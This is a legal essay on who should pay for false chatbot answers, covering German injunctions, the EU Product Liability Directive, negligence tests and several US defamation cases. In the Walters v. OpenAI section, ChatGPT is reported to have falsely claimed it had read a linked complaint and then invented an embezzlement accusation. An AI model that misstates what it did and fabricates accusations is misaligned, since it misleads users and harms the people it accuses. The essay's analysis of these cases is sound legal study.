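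The court thought Aesthetify would have lost under a fault-based rule too. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and a mistake can seriously harm them. The company should therefore have expected the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot would not answer it falsely, which would have been easy. The judges did not decide whether a business is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question.

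They also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check the answers. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more because they regard machines as less prone to error than humans. They cited no research for this claim, though research could test it.

The judgment is not final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that, as of June, the parties had leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. If the reasoning stands, the pharmacy chain could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that another company had built its chatbot, because the chain chose to answer customers' questions with it and could have changed the instructions or blocked certain answers.

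### Injunctions without fault are not damages without fault

None of these courts awarded compensation for harm caused by a false answer. The only payment in Hamm was €260, plus interest, to cover the cost of the consumer association's warning letter. The courts did not ask about fault because the claimants wanted an order to stop. Under German law, a claimant who wants damages for an injury to reputation or health must normally prove intent or negligence. Even the fine for disobeying the Hamm order, which can reach €250,000, applies only if the breach is culpable.

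Two German rulings from September 2025 fit the same pattern. In one, the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited a false claim that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had made about the campaign group Campact. Vetrugno cites the ruling as a case in which the court applied personality rights law to a chatbot's fabrication.

In Frankfurt, a group of doctors challenged a Google AI overview about penis enlargement surgery. They relied on competition law because they feared losing visitors to their website, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. The court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that it dismissed the application because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". Even where fault is irrelevant, a claim can still fail because the output was not false.

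The electrician could therefore get an order in Germany without proving that anyone was careless, but he would ordinarily need to prove fault to recover his lost income. A complaint would help him with both. If the company ignored clear evidence that he had no conviction, he could argue that it was negligent from then on. The woman in hospital needs damages to cover her medical bills and missed work.

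The law can reasonably require less for an injunction than for damages. A company can often comply with an order by blocking one statement about one person, and it loses nothing of value when it stops repeating a falsehood. Damages can cost it a great deal of money for something it did before anyone told it about the problem.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A separate European law, Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, provides for damages without fault. It replaces the 1985 directive that the Court of Justice applied to the horseradish column in *KRONE*, and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Chatbots already on the market by then stay under the old rules, although a substantial later modification can bring them under the new ones.

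The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. One of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers. But the same recital excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books. A chatbot is software that produces information, so both supporters and opponents of strict liability for its output can cite the recital.

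The directive covers the woman's type of injury. The company would argue that a wrong number injured her, as one did the Austrian newspaper reader, and that a number is information, which the directive excludes. She could reply that the exclusion is meant for content that somebody wrote and a file merely carries, whereas the software itself generated this number. An app that miscalculates insulin doses would surely be defective software even though it only displays a figure, and it would be odd to treat a chatbot differently because it puts the figure in a sentence. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

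Even if she wins that point, a wrong answer alone does not prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect that a pharmacy's chatbot will never recommend ten times the right dose, or only that it will do so extremely rarely. This brings back some of the questions about reasonable precautions that strict liability was supposed to avoid. The pharmacy's disclaimer would not settle the matter because, according to the recitals, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

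The directive helps much more with the problem of evidence. Once the woman has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. One example in the recitals is the difficulty of explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut these presumptions.

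A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would be hard to use for hallucinations, which developers know about and measure. The company could more plausibly argue that the woman was partly to blame because she ignored the leaflet in the box, and this may reduce or eliminate her compensation. It cannot exclude its liability in the chatbot's terms of use.

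She would usually claim against the developer. The pharmacy chain would also count as a manufacturer if it had put its own name on the chatbot, as many businesses do.

The electrician gets almost nothing from the directive. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, except for property and data that people use for their work. It does not cover damage to reputation, or income that someone loses only because customers believed a false statement. He would have a claim only if the accusation had caused a medically recognised psychological injury, and even then he would face the dispute over information. To recover for lost customers, he has to rely on national law, which in Germany generally requires him to prove fault.

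### Pricing errors that nobody could prevent

The main objection to strict liability is that it punishes companies for errors they could not have avoided. If a developer has tested its model thoroughly and done everything else currently possible to prevent errors, it has done nothing wrong and cannot improve its conduct, so making it pay for the remaining mistakes may seem unfair.

Defenders reply that under strict liability in damages, a company whose chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a million may keep offering it, as long as it compensates the people who are hurt. Jeppesen lost several of these cases and went on selling charts. Paying damages also need not imply blame. Somebody has to bear the cost of an unavoidable error, and leaving it with the woman in hospital is no fairer than charging the company, since she could not have improved the model either.

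An injunction, by contrast, forbids the error, so Google cannot pay damages and keep calling the publishers a scam. Google told the Munich court that its updated system no longer displayed the original text, but the court found that the algorithms might produce it again and issued the order. This is tolerable because the order covers particular statements about two named companies, and Google can look for those statements and block them, whereas it could not obey an order never to display a false statement about anyone.

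A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download for free can't spread the cost of liability across paying customers, and may not know who is using the model. Strict liability could lead it to stop publishing. The rule is easier to apply to the pharmacy chain, which knows what its customers will ask about, can buy insurance and can recover the premium through its prices.

Even companies that charge for their service may refuse to answer useful questions, because they would pay for the harm from wrong answers but cannot charge for the full benefit of correct ones. This concern is greatest for general-purpose chatbots, which answer questions on almost every subject.

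Strict liability also needs a clear definition of an error. The Munich judges had to go through the overview sentence by sentence, separating facts from opinions. They classed the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, and prohibited it only because it rested on the false link to the subscription traps. Claims about a drug dose or a criminal conviction are much easier to classify. If a chatbot instead told the homeowner that the electrician was overpriced, a court would have trouble finding a false statement to hold the company liable for.

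## The case for reasonable care

Supporters of a negligence rule think it is fair because it judges developers on things they can control, such as how thoroughly they test a model, which sources they give it and how they respond to complaints. Developers can't choose which sentences the model will get wrong.

In theory, negligence leads companies to take the same precautions as strict liability would, provided that courts can judge which precautions are reasonable. Even a company that pays for every error will skip a precaution that costs more than the compensation it would save. Negligence leaves the losses from the remaining errors with people like the electrician, but a developer doesn't have to withdraw a useful service for fear of errors that nobody knows how to prevent.

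### The Learned Hand test

The best-known test of a reasonable precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, drifted against a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was on board to notice that it was leaking.

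Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept somebody on board during working hours.

The same comparison works for a filter that checks accusations against named people. The law professor Eugene Volokh suggests such a filter in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. He had asked GPT-4 for ten American law professors convicted of crimes. It named two, including a real professor who it said had faced allegations of plagiarism. When Volokh asked for more detail, the model withdrew the claim and apologised. He reasoned that if a model can spot such an error on a second look, the company could make it automatically recheck any answer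 that seems to accuse someone of misconduct.

Suppose that a chatbot makes 10 million accusations a year against named people, and that 1% of them, or 100,000, are false. A filter stops 70,000 of the false ones. One in a hundred of those would have cost somebody an average of $5,000, so the filter prevents 700 injuries, worth $3.5 million. It costs $1 million a year to run and also blocks some true accusations that users would have valued at $500,000, so B, the burden of using it, is $1.5 million. Because that is less than the $3.5 million in harm prevented, a company that does without the filter is negligent.

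The company could also pay people to review every accusation that passes the filter, at $2 per accusation. The table compares the two precautions using the same invented figures.

| | Automatic filter | Human review on top of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost (B) | $1.5 million | about $20 million |
| False accusations stopped | 70,000 | 25,000 more |
| Harm prevented (P × L) | $3.5 million | $1.25 million more |
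| Negligent to omit it? | Yes | No |

If the company runs the filter and it misses the false claim that the electrician was convicted of fraud, he gets nothing. If the company has no filter, he still has to show that one would probably have caught this particular answer. He can show this if the filter would have stopped 70% of false accusations, but not if it would have stopped only 45%. The 45% filter would still be worth its cost, since it would prevent $2.25 million of harm. But nobody else could show that it would probably have helped them either, so a company might omit a worthwhile precaution and never pay damages.

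Courts seldom have figures this neat, and reputations have no market price. The test is still useful because both sides must argue about a particular precaution. A general complaint that the model makes mistakes is not enough.

### Who may rely on a careless answer

Judges have long worried that one careless sentence could reach thousands of people and make its author liable to all of them. They therefore limit who can sue when the harm is purely financial.

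Until *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), people in England who lost money because of a careless statement generally had no claim without a contract. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether a client called Easipower could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which replied that the company was good for its ordinary business. Hedley Byrne relied on the reply and lost about £17,000 when Easipower failed.

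In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords held that a person can owe a duty of care when answering a question if he knows, or should know, that the other person is trusting his skill and judgement. Lord Reid thought that a reasonable person in this position could refuse to answer, answer while disclaiming responsibility, or simply answer and accept the duty that follows. Heller had written that its reply was "without responsibility", so Hedley Byrne lost.

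A chatbot company would argue that its disclaimer protects it as Heller's did, but that argument is weaker when the user is a consumer. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 made many such disclaimers ineffective unless they were reasonable. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush*, the House of Lords applied the Act in favour of a woman who had bought a house relying on a surveyor's careless valuation. The Lords noted that she was paying for the report and that buyers of modest homes commonly relied on such valuations.

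US courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Its 1977 rule on negligent misrepresentation covers anyone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others' business transactions. Ordinarily, only two kinds of people can recover: the intended recipient, and members of a limited group whom the supplier means to guide or knows the recipient means to guide. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind. For example, an accountant who prepares figures for one bank's loan decision is not automatically liable to every investor who later sees them.

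A chatbot's user easily meets the first part of this test, because the answer is for that user. The second part is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer had no particular transaction in mind. But the user's question often makes the transaction clear. If a shop owner asks how much sales tax to charge, the system has enough information to identify what the answer is for.

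The woman in hospital doesn't need this rule, because the Restatement has a separate one for careless information that leads to physical harm, which doesn't require a business transaction. She would still have to show that she reasonably relied on the answer.

### Credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, is a closer model for the electrician, who relied on nothing. Credit bureaus compile files on people's debts and payments and sell reports to lenders and other businesses. The Act requires a bureau preparing a report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The goal is demanding, but the duty concerns procedures, so a wrong report does not by itself make the bureau liable.

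Like a chatbot company, a credit bureau produces huge numbers of automated statements about people. It has no first-hand knowledge of the events it reports, and it can easily confuse two people with similar names, as Google's AI Mode did with two former professors in the Aachen case. The person described is not the customer and often learns of a mistake only after losing a loan or a job. Before 1970, most US states gave credit reports a special privilege in defamation law, so consumers usually had to prove malice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act still restricts defamation claims against bureaus, but it lets consumers sue for carelessness.

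The Act also makes small claims worth bringing. A consumer who proves negligence recovers actual losses and legal fees. If the bureau broke the law knowingly or recklessly, the consumer can instead recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court may add punitive damages.

The case of Sergio Ramirez shows how the rule applies to a false accusation. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell him a car because his report from the credit bureau TransUnion described him as a potential match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Comparing dates of birth as well would have eliminated many false matches at little cost. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully failed to follow reasonable procedures, and awarded more than $60 million to Ramirez and 8,184 other people. In 2021 the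 Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of them could sue over the false match, because the rest had not shown that TransUnion had sent their reports to any business.

The Act has been much less successful at making reports accurate. In a 2013 study for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About one in five found an error that a bureau corrected after they disputed it, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. The study can't show how many errors there would have been without the Act, but many remained after more than forty years of a legal duty to aim for "maximum possible accuracy".

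The Act itself would rarely apply to a chatbot, because it covers reports meant for decisions about matters such as credit, insurance and employment. A homeowner's casual question about an electrician probably falls outside it. Under the Act, consumers can ask to see the file a bureau keeps on them and dispute an entry. A legislature that copied the rule would have to adapt it, because a language model has no such file and may word its answer differently each time. The electrician could not inspect everything it might say about him.

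### Air Canada's bereavement fare

A small Canadian case applied the law of negligent misstatement to a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt paid about $1,640 for flights there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

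In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. He found that it owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why its webpage was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

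These are good reasons for finding that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but they have little to do with whether Air Canada took reasonable care. The airline gave no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, or even of whether the chatbot used a language model. In effect, the tribunal inferred carelessness from a wrong answer and the lack of any explanation. In an email to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the private law scholar Steve Hedley described the ruling, with some reason, as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024). The outcome is nevertheless easy to defend under the Hand test, since Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers about refunds with its own refund policy at very little cost.

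Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and the tribunal's fees. The case was practical only because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal where neither side needed a lawyer. In an ordinary court, legal fees could easily have exceeded the award, and an airline that expects few customers to sue has little financial reason to fix the error.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia case shows how the same standard works when the defendant does give evidence of its care. Mark Walters hosts two national radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist and foundation board member, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a defence filing, gives the fullest account of what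 he typed.

Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. When he entered the link again, it apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit accusing an unnamed treasurer of embezzlement. He asked "can you read this" and repeated the link. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. At his request, it produced a paragraph presented as part of the complaint.

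Riehl already had the real complaint and knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. He searched for news of the accusation and found nothing, then called the head of the foundation, who told him it was "completely made up". He never published the accusation. OpenAI argued that he had recognised the error at once, but he testified that he had wondered for a time whether ChatGPT had found some other, non-public lawsuit against Walters.

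In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ended the case without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

The judge's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. She relied on OpenAI's warnings, ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, and Riehl's own experience of ChatGPT inventing things. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), a New York University brief that supported neither side, had urged the court to treat disclaimers as only part of the context. It pointed out that OpenAI also marketed ChatGPT as reliable, and that ChatGPT had contradicted its own statements about its limits.

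The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's finding that Walters had presented "no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have employed". He also had not shown that OpenAI fell short of such procedures. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters offered no expert to contradict him.

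The judge also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he would have had to prove actual malice even if OpenAI had been negligent. OpenAI argued that proving malice meant identifying a person at the company who knew the statement was probably false. No employee reads a chatbot's answers before they appear, so if other courts accept that argument, a public figure will have almost no chance of winning a lawsuit over an answer that nobody has yet complained about.

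The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The plaintiff's main negligence argument in Walters v. OpenAI was that the company should not have released ChatGPT at all. His lawyer said that a prudent man would not unleash a system that "makes up random false statements about others", according to the ABA Journal. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

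She was right that knowing a product will sometimes fail is not enough to prove negligence. Carmakers, for example, know that some of their cars will crash. But releasing a product can be negligent if the likely harm exceeds the benefits, or if the company could have made it much safer at a modest cost before launch. Walters might have argued that OpenAI should have checked accusations against named people, or stopped ChatGPT from claiming to have read a document that it could not open. Either would have been an ordinary negligence argument, requiring evidence that the precaution was feasible and would have worked.

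### Proving carelessness from outside the company

Critics can still point to the *Walters* decision as a sign that negligence comes close to immunity. OpenAI cited a Georgia precedent under which the standard of care in defamation is "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself". Goldman observes that a company as dominant as OpenAI practically sets the industry's standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller competitors may not. If no developer checks accusations against named people, a developer that skips the check is following industry practice, even when the check would clearly be justified under the Hand test.

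Hand himself rejected this use of custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tug owners at the time did not supply them. Hand still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds the same principle in a 1905 legal treatise on lifts, which treated industry practice as relevant but not decisive in judging whether a builder had been careful.

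Courts defer more to custom when they judge doctors, and the Georgia rule for publishers resembles that approach. The approach is a poor fit for AI developers because doctors owe duties to the patients whom their customs are meant to protect, while the electrician is a stranger to the developer. Competition gives the industry little reason to adopt a precaution for his benefit.

The second difficulty is access to evidence. In the United States a claimant can demand internal documents and question employees before trial. Walters had that opportunity and still produced no evidence of carelessness, so his defeat doesn't prove that a better-prepared claimant would fail. Volokh found one possible starting point in a public document, OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4, which discussed many harmful kinds of output but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. He thinks it might be unreasonable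 for a company to work hard to prevent offensive but lawful content while ignoring false accusations.

The cost of using such evidence is a bigger obstacle. Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms in the *Walters* case. An electrician who has lost one job could not sensibly pay an expert to examine a developer's testing records, and he may not be able to find out who received the false answer. *Inevitable Errors* (Lidsky and Daves, 2025) proposes that developers be required to keep search records for a limited time so that claimants can prove harm to their reputations. In return, developers would get some "breathing space" for hallucinations, and those that meet their duties would count as distributors of information, which are harder to sue than publishers.

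Dickinson replies that ordinary law is already adequate. Liability for defamation depends on whether the company was at fault in publishing the statement, and has never required a human being to write the words. He cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On this view, a developer is liable if a defective design caused the false accusation, or if it kept publishing the accusation after learning of it and having a chance to correct it. Musser and colleagues similarly propose using product liability law to judge design choices made before release, and the law on supervising agents to judge a company's oversight afterwards.

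For cases where nobody can find the particular mistake, Dickinson points to *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under this doctrine, a court can presume negligence if that kind of accident ordinarily doesn't happen without it. The classic example is a barrel of flour that fell from a dealer's window onto a passer-by. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, a federal court let a claim proceed even though the claimant's expert could not identify a precise software bug.

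The doctrine would help the woman in hospital more than the electrician. A pharmacy's chatbot covers a limited number of drugs, each with an official leaflet, so a tenfold overdose suggests that somebody failed to connect it to the leaflets or test it properly. A general-purpose model can invent a conviction even when its developer has been careful, so it is hard to presume negligence from the false answer alone.

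Dickinson also describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis that doesn't require examining how the system works. An AI would count as reasonable if it caused less harm at a task than the weighted average for everyone who performs it, human or machine. This could work for questions about drug doses, if researchers measured how often pharmacists and rival chatbots get them wrong. The test is harder to apply when a chatbot tells a stranger about an electrician's past, because it is harder to identify who else performs that task. The test could also excuse a company that omits a cheap and effective filter, if its overall record is better than average.

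Dickinson accepts that some injured people will recover no damages and considers private insurance a more efficient way to cover such losses. The woman may well have health insurance, but the electrician is unlikely to have a policy that pays when a chatbot calls him a fraudster.

Negligence could also prove too strict. In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh notes that companies may fear juries will sympathise with injured individuals and condemn even the best available design because it still produced some false statements. That fear could discourage useful products as well as careless ones. Negligence could plausibly be too lenient or too strict, because a standard as open as reasonable care depends heavily on who can afford to reach a jury.

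The history of credit reporting also counts against Dickinson's general preference for leaving new technologies to the common law. Ordinary defamation law protected credit bureaus so well that Congress wrote a special statute. The statute still kept the flexible standard of reasonable procedures and did not prescribe particular technology. Some federal courts have since allowed consumers, in suitable cases, to use the error itself as evidence of unreasonable procedures, so those consumers do not have to reconstruct how the bureau works.

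A statute for chatbots could go further and presume fault. Once the electrician had shown that an answer falsely accused him of a crime, the company would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable to escape liability. It already has the testing records it would need. US courts might object to this presumption in a defamation case, because the First Amendment limits liability without fault, but the presumption would face no such obstacle in Europe.

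## What reasonable care would require of AI companies

A company can't prove its procedures were reasonable until someone decides what reasonable procedures include. Courts have ruled on little of this, but scholars, regulators and legislatures have proposed specific duties. The most developed is a duty to stop repeating a falsehood after someone has pointed it out.

### Blocking a falsehood after a complaint

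Volokh (2023) tentatively argues in *Large Libel Models* that a company may act with actual malice if it learns that its software is producing a particular false accusation and refuses to act. Companies would therefore need a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely similar to the US copyright rules under which websites take down infringing material after a complaint.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives the example of a man it calls R.R. A chatbot invented a federal prosecution of him and attributed fake quotations to publications. R.R. could report this to the company, and an employee could confirm the error with a few searches. The company would then add the accusation to a list and use a filter to remove any match from the chatbot's finished answers, without having to retrain the model.

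Volokh compares the company to a reporter who phones R.R. before publishing and is told that he never pleaded guilty to anything. A reporter who ignored the denial would risk liability even if R.R. were a public official. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that might have disproved its story. Even a bookshop, which writes nothing, can be liable if it keeps selling a book after learning it is libelous.

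The hard part is recognising a match, because a model can word the same accusation in many ways. If the electrician complains about the sentence "He was convicted of fraud", a search for those words will miss "He served time for swindling customers". It will also miss a "Yes" in reply to a homeowner who asks whether he has a criminal record.

Blocking a person's name is easy but crude. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been convicted in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. The block stopped the falsehood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from describing his real role in the scandal or mentioning anyone else called Brian Hood.

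A better filter would use a second language model to check whether any answer that mentions the electrician's name states or implies that he had a fraud conviction. The model would need his town and trade to tell him apart from others with the same name. The filter should let through the true sentence "A chatbot once falsely accused him of fraud". It would cost little to run because it would check only answers that contain a listed name.

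Volokh accepts that any filter will block some harmless sentences and miss some false ones. He would require only reasonable steps, and would expect a company that considers blocking infeasible to prove it. A court could test the filter by having an expert ask the model about the electrician in several hundred different ways. If the filter catches only the exact sentence the electrician complained about, the company has made little effort.

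The filter protects him only where the developer runs it. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, other people's copies will keep producing the accusation. If a business pays to use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can apply the filter there, and a duty to block should cover those customers too.

James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, sued Google over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September. Keene alleges that he first complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. He alleges that an overview again gave him a life sentence in June 2026, and that later ones called him a "successful drug/gun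 dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". A filter for the life-sentence claim would have caught the June answer, but not the later ones. To catch those, Google would have needed to treat his first complaint as a sign that its system was unreliable about him generally, and to test its other outputs about him.

Notice to the AI company can't settle every dispute. If a newspaper has accused the electrician of fraud and he denies it, Volokh would not make the company investigate who is right. The Munich court demanded more of Google by making it show that some of its damaging claims were probably true. Volokh's limit makes sense when the model accurately reports what a credible source has alleged, but it doesn't protect an accusation that appears in no source.

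Some reformers would make notice a condition of any liability. *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, proposes that AI companies keep Section 230 protection unless the claimant gives enough detail to verify the fabrication and shows concrete harm, and the company fails to act within a reasonable time, given its scale and what is technically feasible. This would give companies a clear procedure to follow, but it would also excuse every false answer given before the first complaint, including the one that made the electrician lose his job.

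Volokh, however, thinks a private person may also have a negligence claim based on precautions the company should have taken earlier. In tests he ran in 2023, the quotations that chatbots attributed to real people or publications were often wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy therefore suggests that companies check that a quotation exists before displaying it or, if that is infeasible, leave out the quotation marks, because readers take them to mean that the words are real.

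### Starbuck's warnings to Google

One question in *Starbuck v. Google* is whether ignored complaints can prove actual malice. Robby Starbuck alleges that he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google had by then merged Bard into Gemini.

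Starbuck wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made after that, between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of assault and pleaded guilty to a shooting. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage Judge Meghan Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win. She reasoned that his letters might have identified the same false statements, reached the people responsible for Gemini's output, and led to no correction even though one was feasible. She had not seen the letters, so she did not know whether they mentioned any of the 22 statements.

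Adams distinguished *Walters*, in which the judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false, whereas Starbuck alleges that he told Google beforehand. Adams also declined to consider Google's disclaimers yet, because she had no evidence of which users saw them or how prominent they were.

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is the chatbot's own output. He alleges that it generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and a count of 2,843,917 users to whom it had given false statements about him. Google objected that he can't rely on the chatbot's statements while alleging that it habitually makes things up. Adams answered that she could not assume in Google's favour that these particular statements were false. She wrote that the chatbot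 might be able to examine its own design, and that discovery could show whether it had.

There is little reason to think that it could. A language model does not ordinarily see its developer's internal discussions or other users' conversations, so it would answer a question about either the same way it answers a question about an unfamiliar person's birthday. An exact figure such as 2,843,917 is as easy to invent as a date. Google's logs would be far better evidence of what users saw, and its employees' emails better evidence of what the employees intended.

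Adams left open both whether AI output can be defamatory at all and whose knowledge counts. A public figure must eventually prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling its engineers. Adams would not rule out that the legal department shared responsibility for policing the output. If other courts do rule that out, a company could avoid a finding of actual malice by keeping complaints from its engineers, so a sensible duty would also require the company to pass complaints on to them.

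*Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, raises another objection to relying on notice, which is that courts typically judge fault at the time of publication, so a failure to correct something afterwards may not count. This is a good defence for a newspaper that printed one article and then received a complaint, but a much weaker one for a chatbot company, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. If Gemini accused Starbuck of rape on 14 August, two days after his second letter, Google had received the warning before that publication.

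### Judging the company's conduct

The search for malice inside Google shows that a rule about states of mind suits software poorly. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, but current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. If a company replaces its staff with software, harm that once led to liability could therefore go without a remedy.

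An AI system can be compared to an agent acting for the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. The law should hold such agents to objective standards, under which a court asks how the system behaved and what precautions were available. Those people and companies would be responsible for the system's behavior. A business should not owe customers less care because a chatbot, rather than an employee, answers their questions.

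The argument fits the electrician's case well, since a court using an objective standard doesn't have to find an engineer who had heard of him. An objective standard can't simply replace actual malice for public figures, because the Supreme Court derived that requirement from the First Amendment. In their cases, a company's conduct after a complaint is probably the nearest substitute.

An objective standard still depends on what a careful company would have foreseen. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk and not a random glitch. They simplify a language model to a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when the model chooses the next one. They represent each of four kinds of text as a short list of numbers: undisputed facts, sound legal argument, a hard legal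 question and invented case law. In their worked example, the model produces six pieces of sound argument before switching to an invented case, and they attribute the switch to the hard question.

Their numbers don't support that explanation. In their arithmetic, the hard question makes sound argument more likely relative to invention, so removing it makes the model invent a case sooner. The model switches to invention because, with the numbers they chose, each piece of sound argument moves it closer to inventing a case. The example therefore gives little evidence about when real systems fabricate.

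Developers already measure hallucinations and warn users about them, so the legal point doesn't depend on the physics. After *Walters*, knowing about hallucinations won't by itself prove that a company was careless, but a company that knew should have looked for precautions worth taking under the Learned Hand test.

A Minnesota case may show how this works for a claimant who is not a public figure. In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that some customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview had invented the accusation and cited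 sources that did not contain it.

If that is right, Google could have taken an obvious precaution. Its system had the cited pages and could have checked, before displaying the claim, whether any of them mentioned such a lawsuit.

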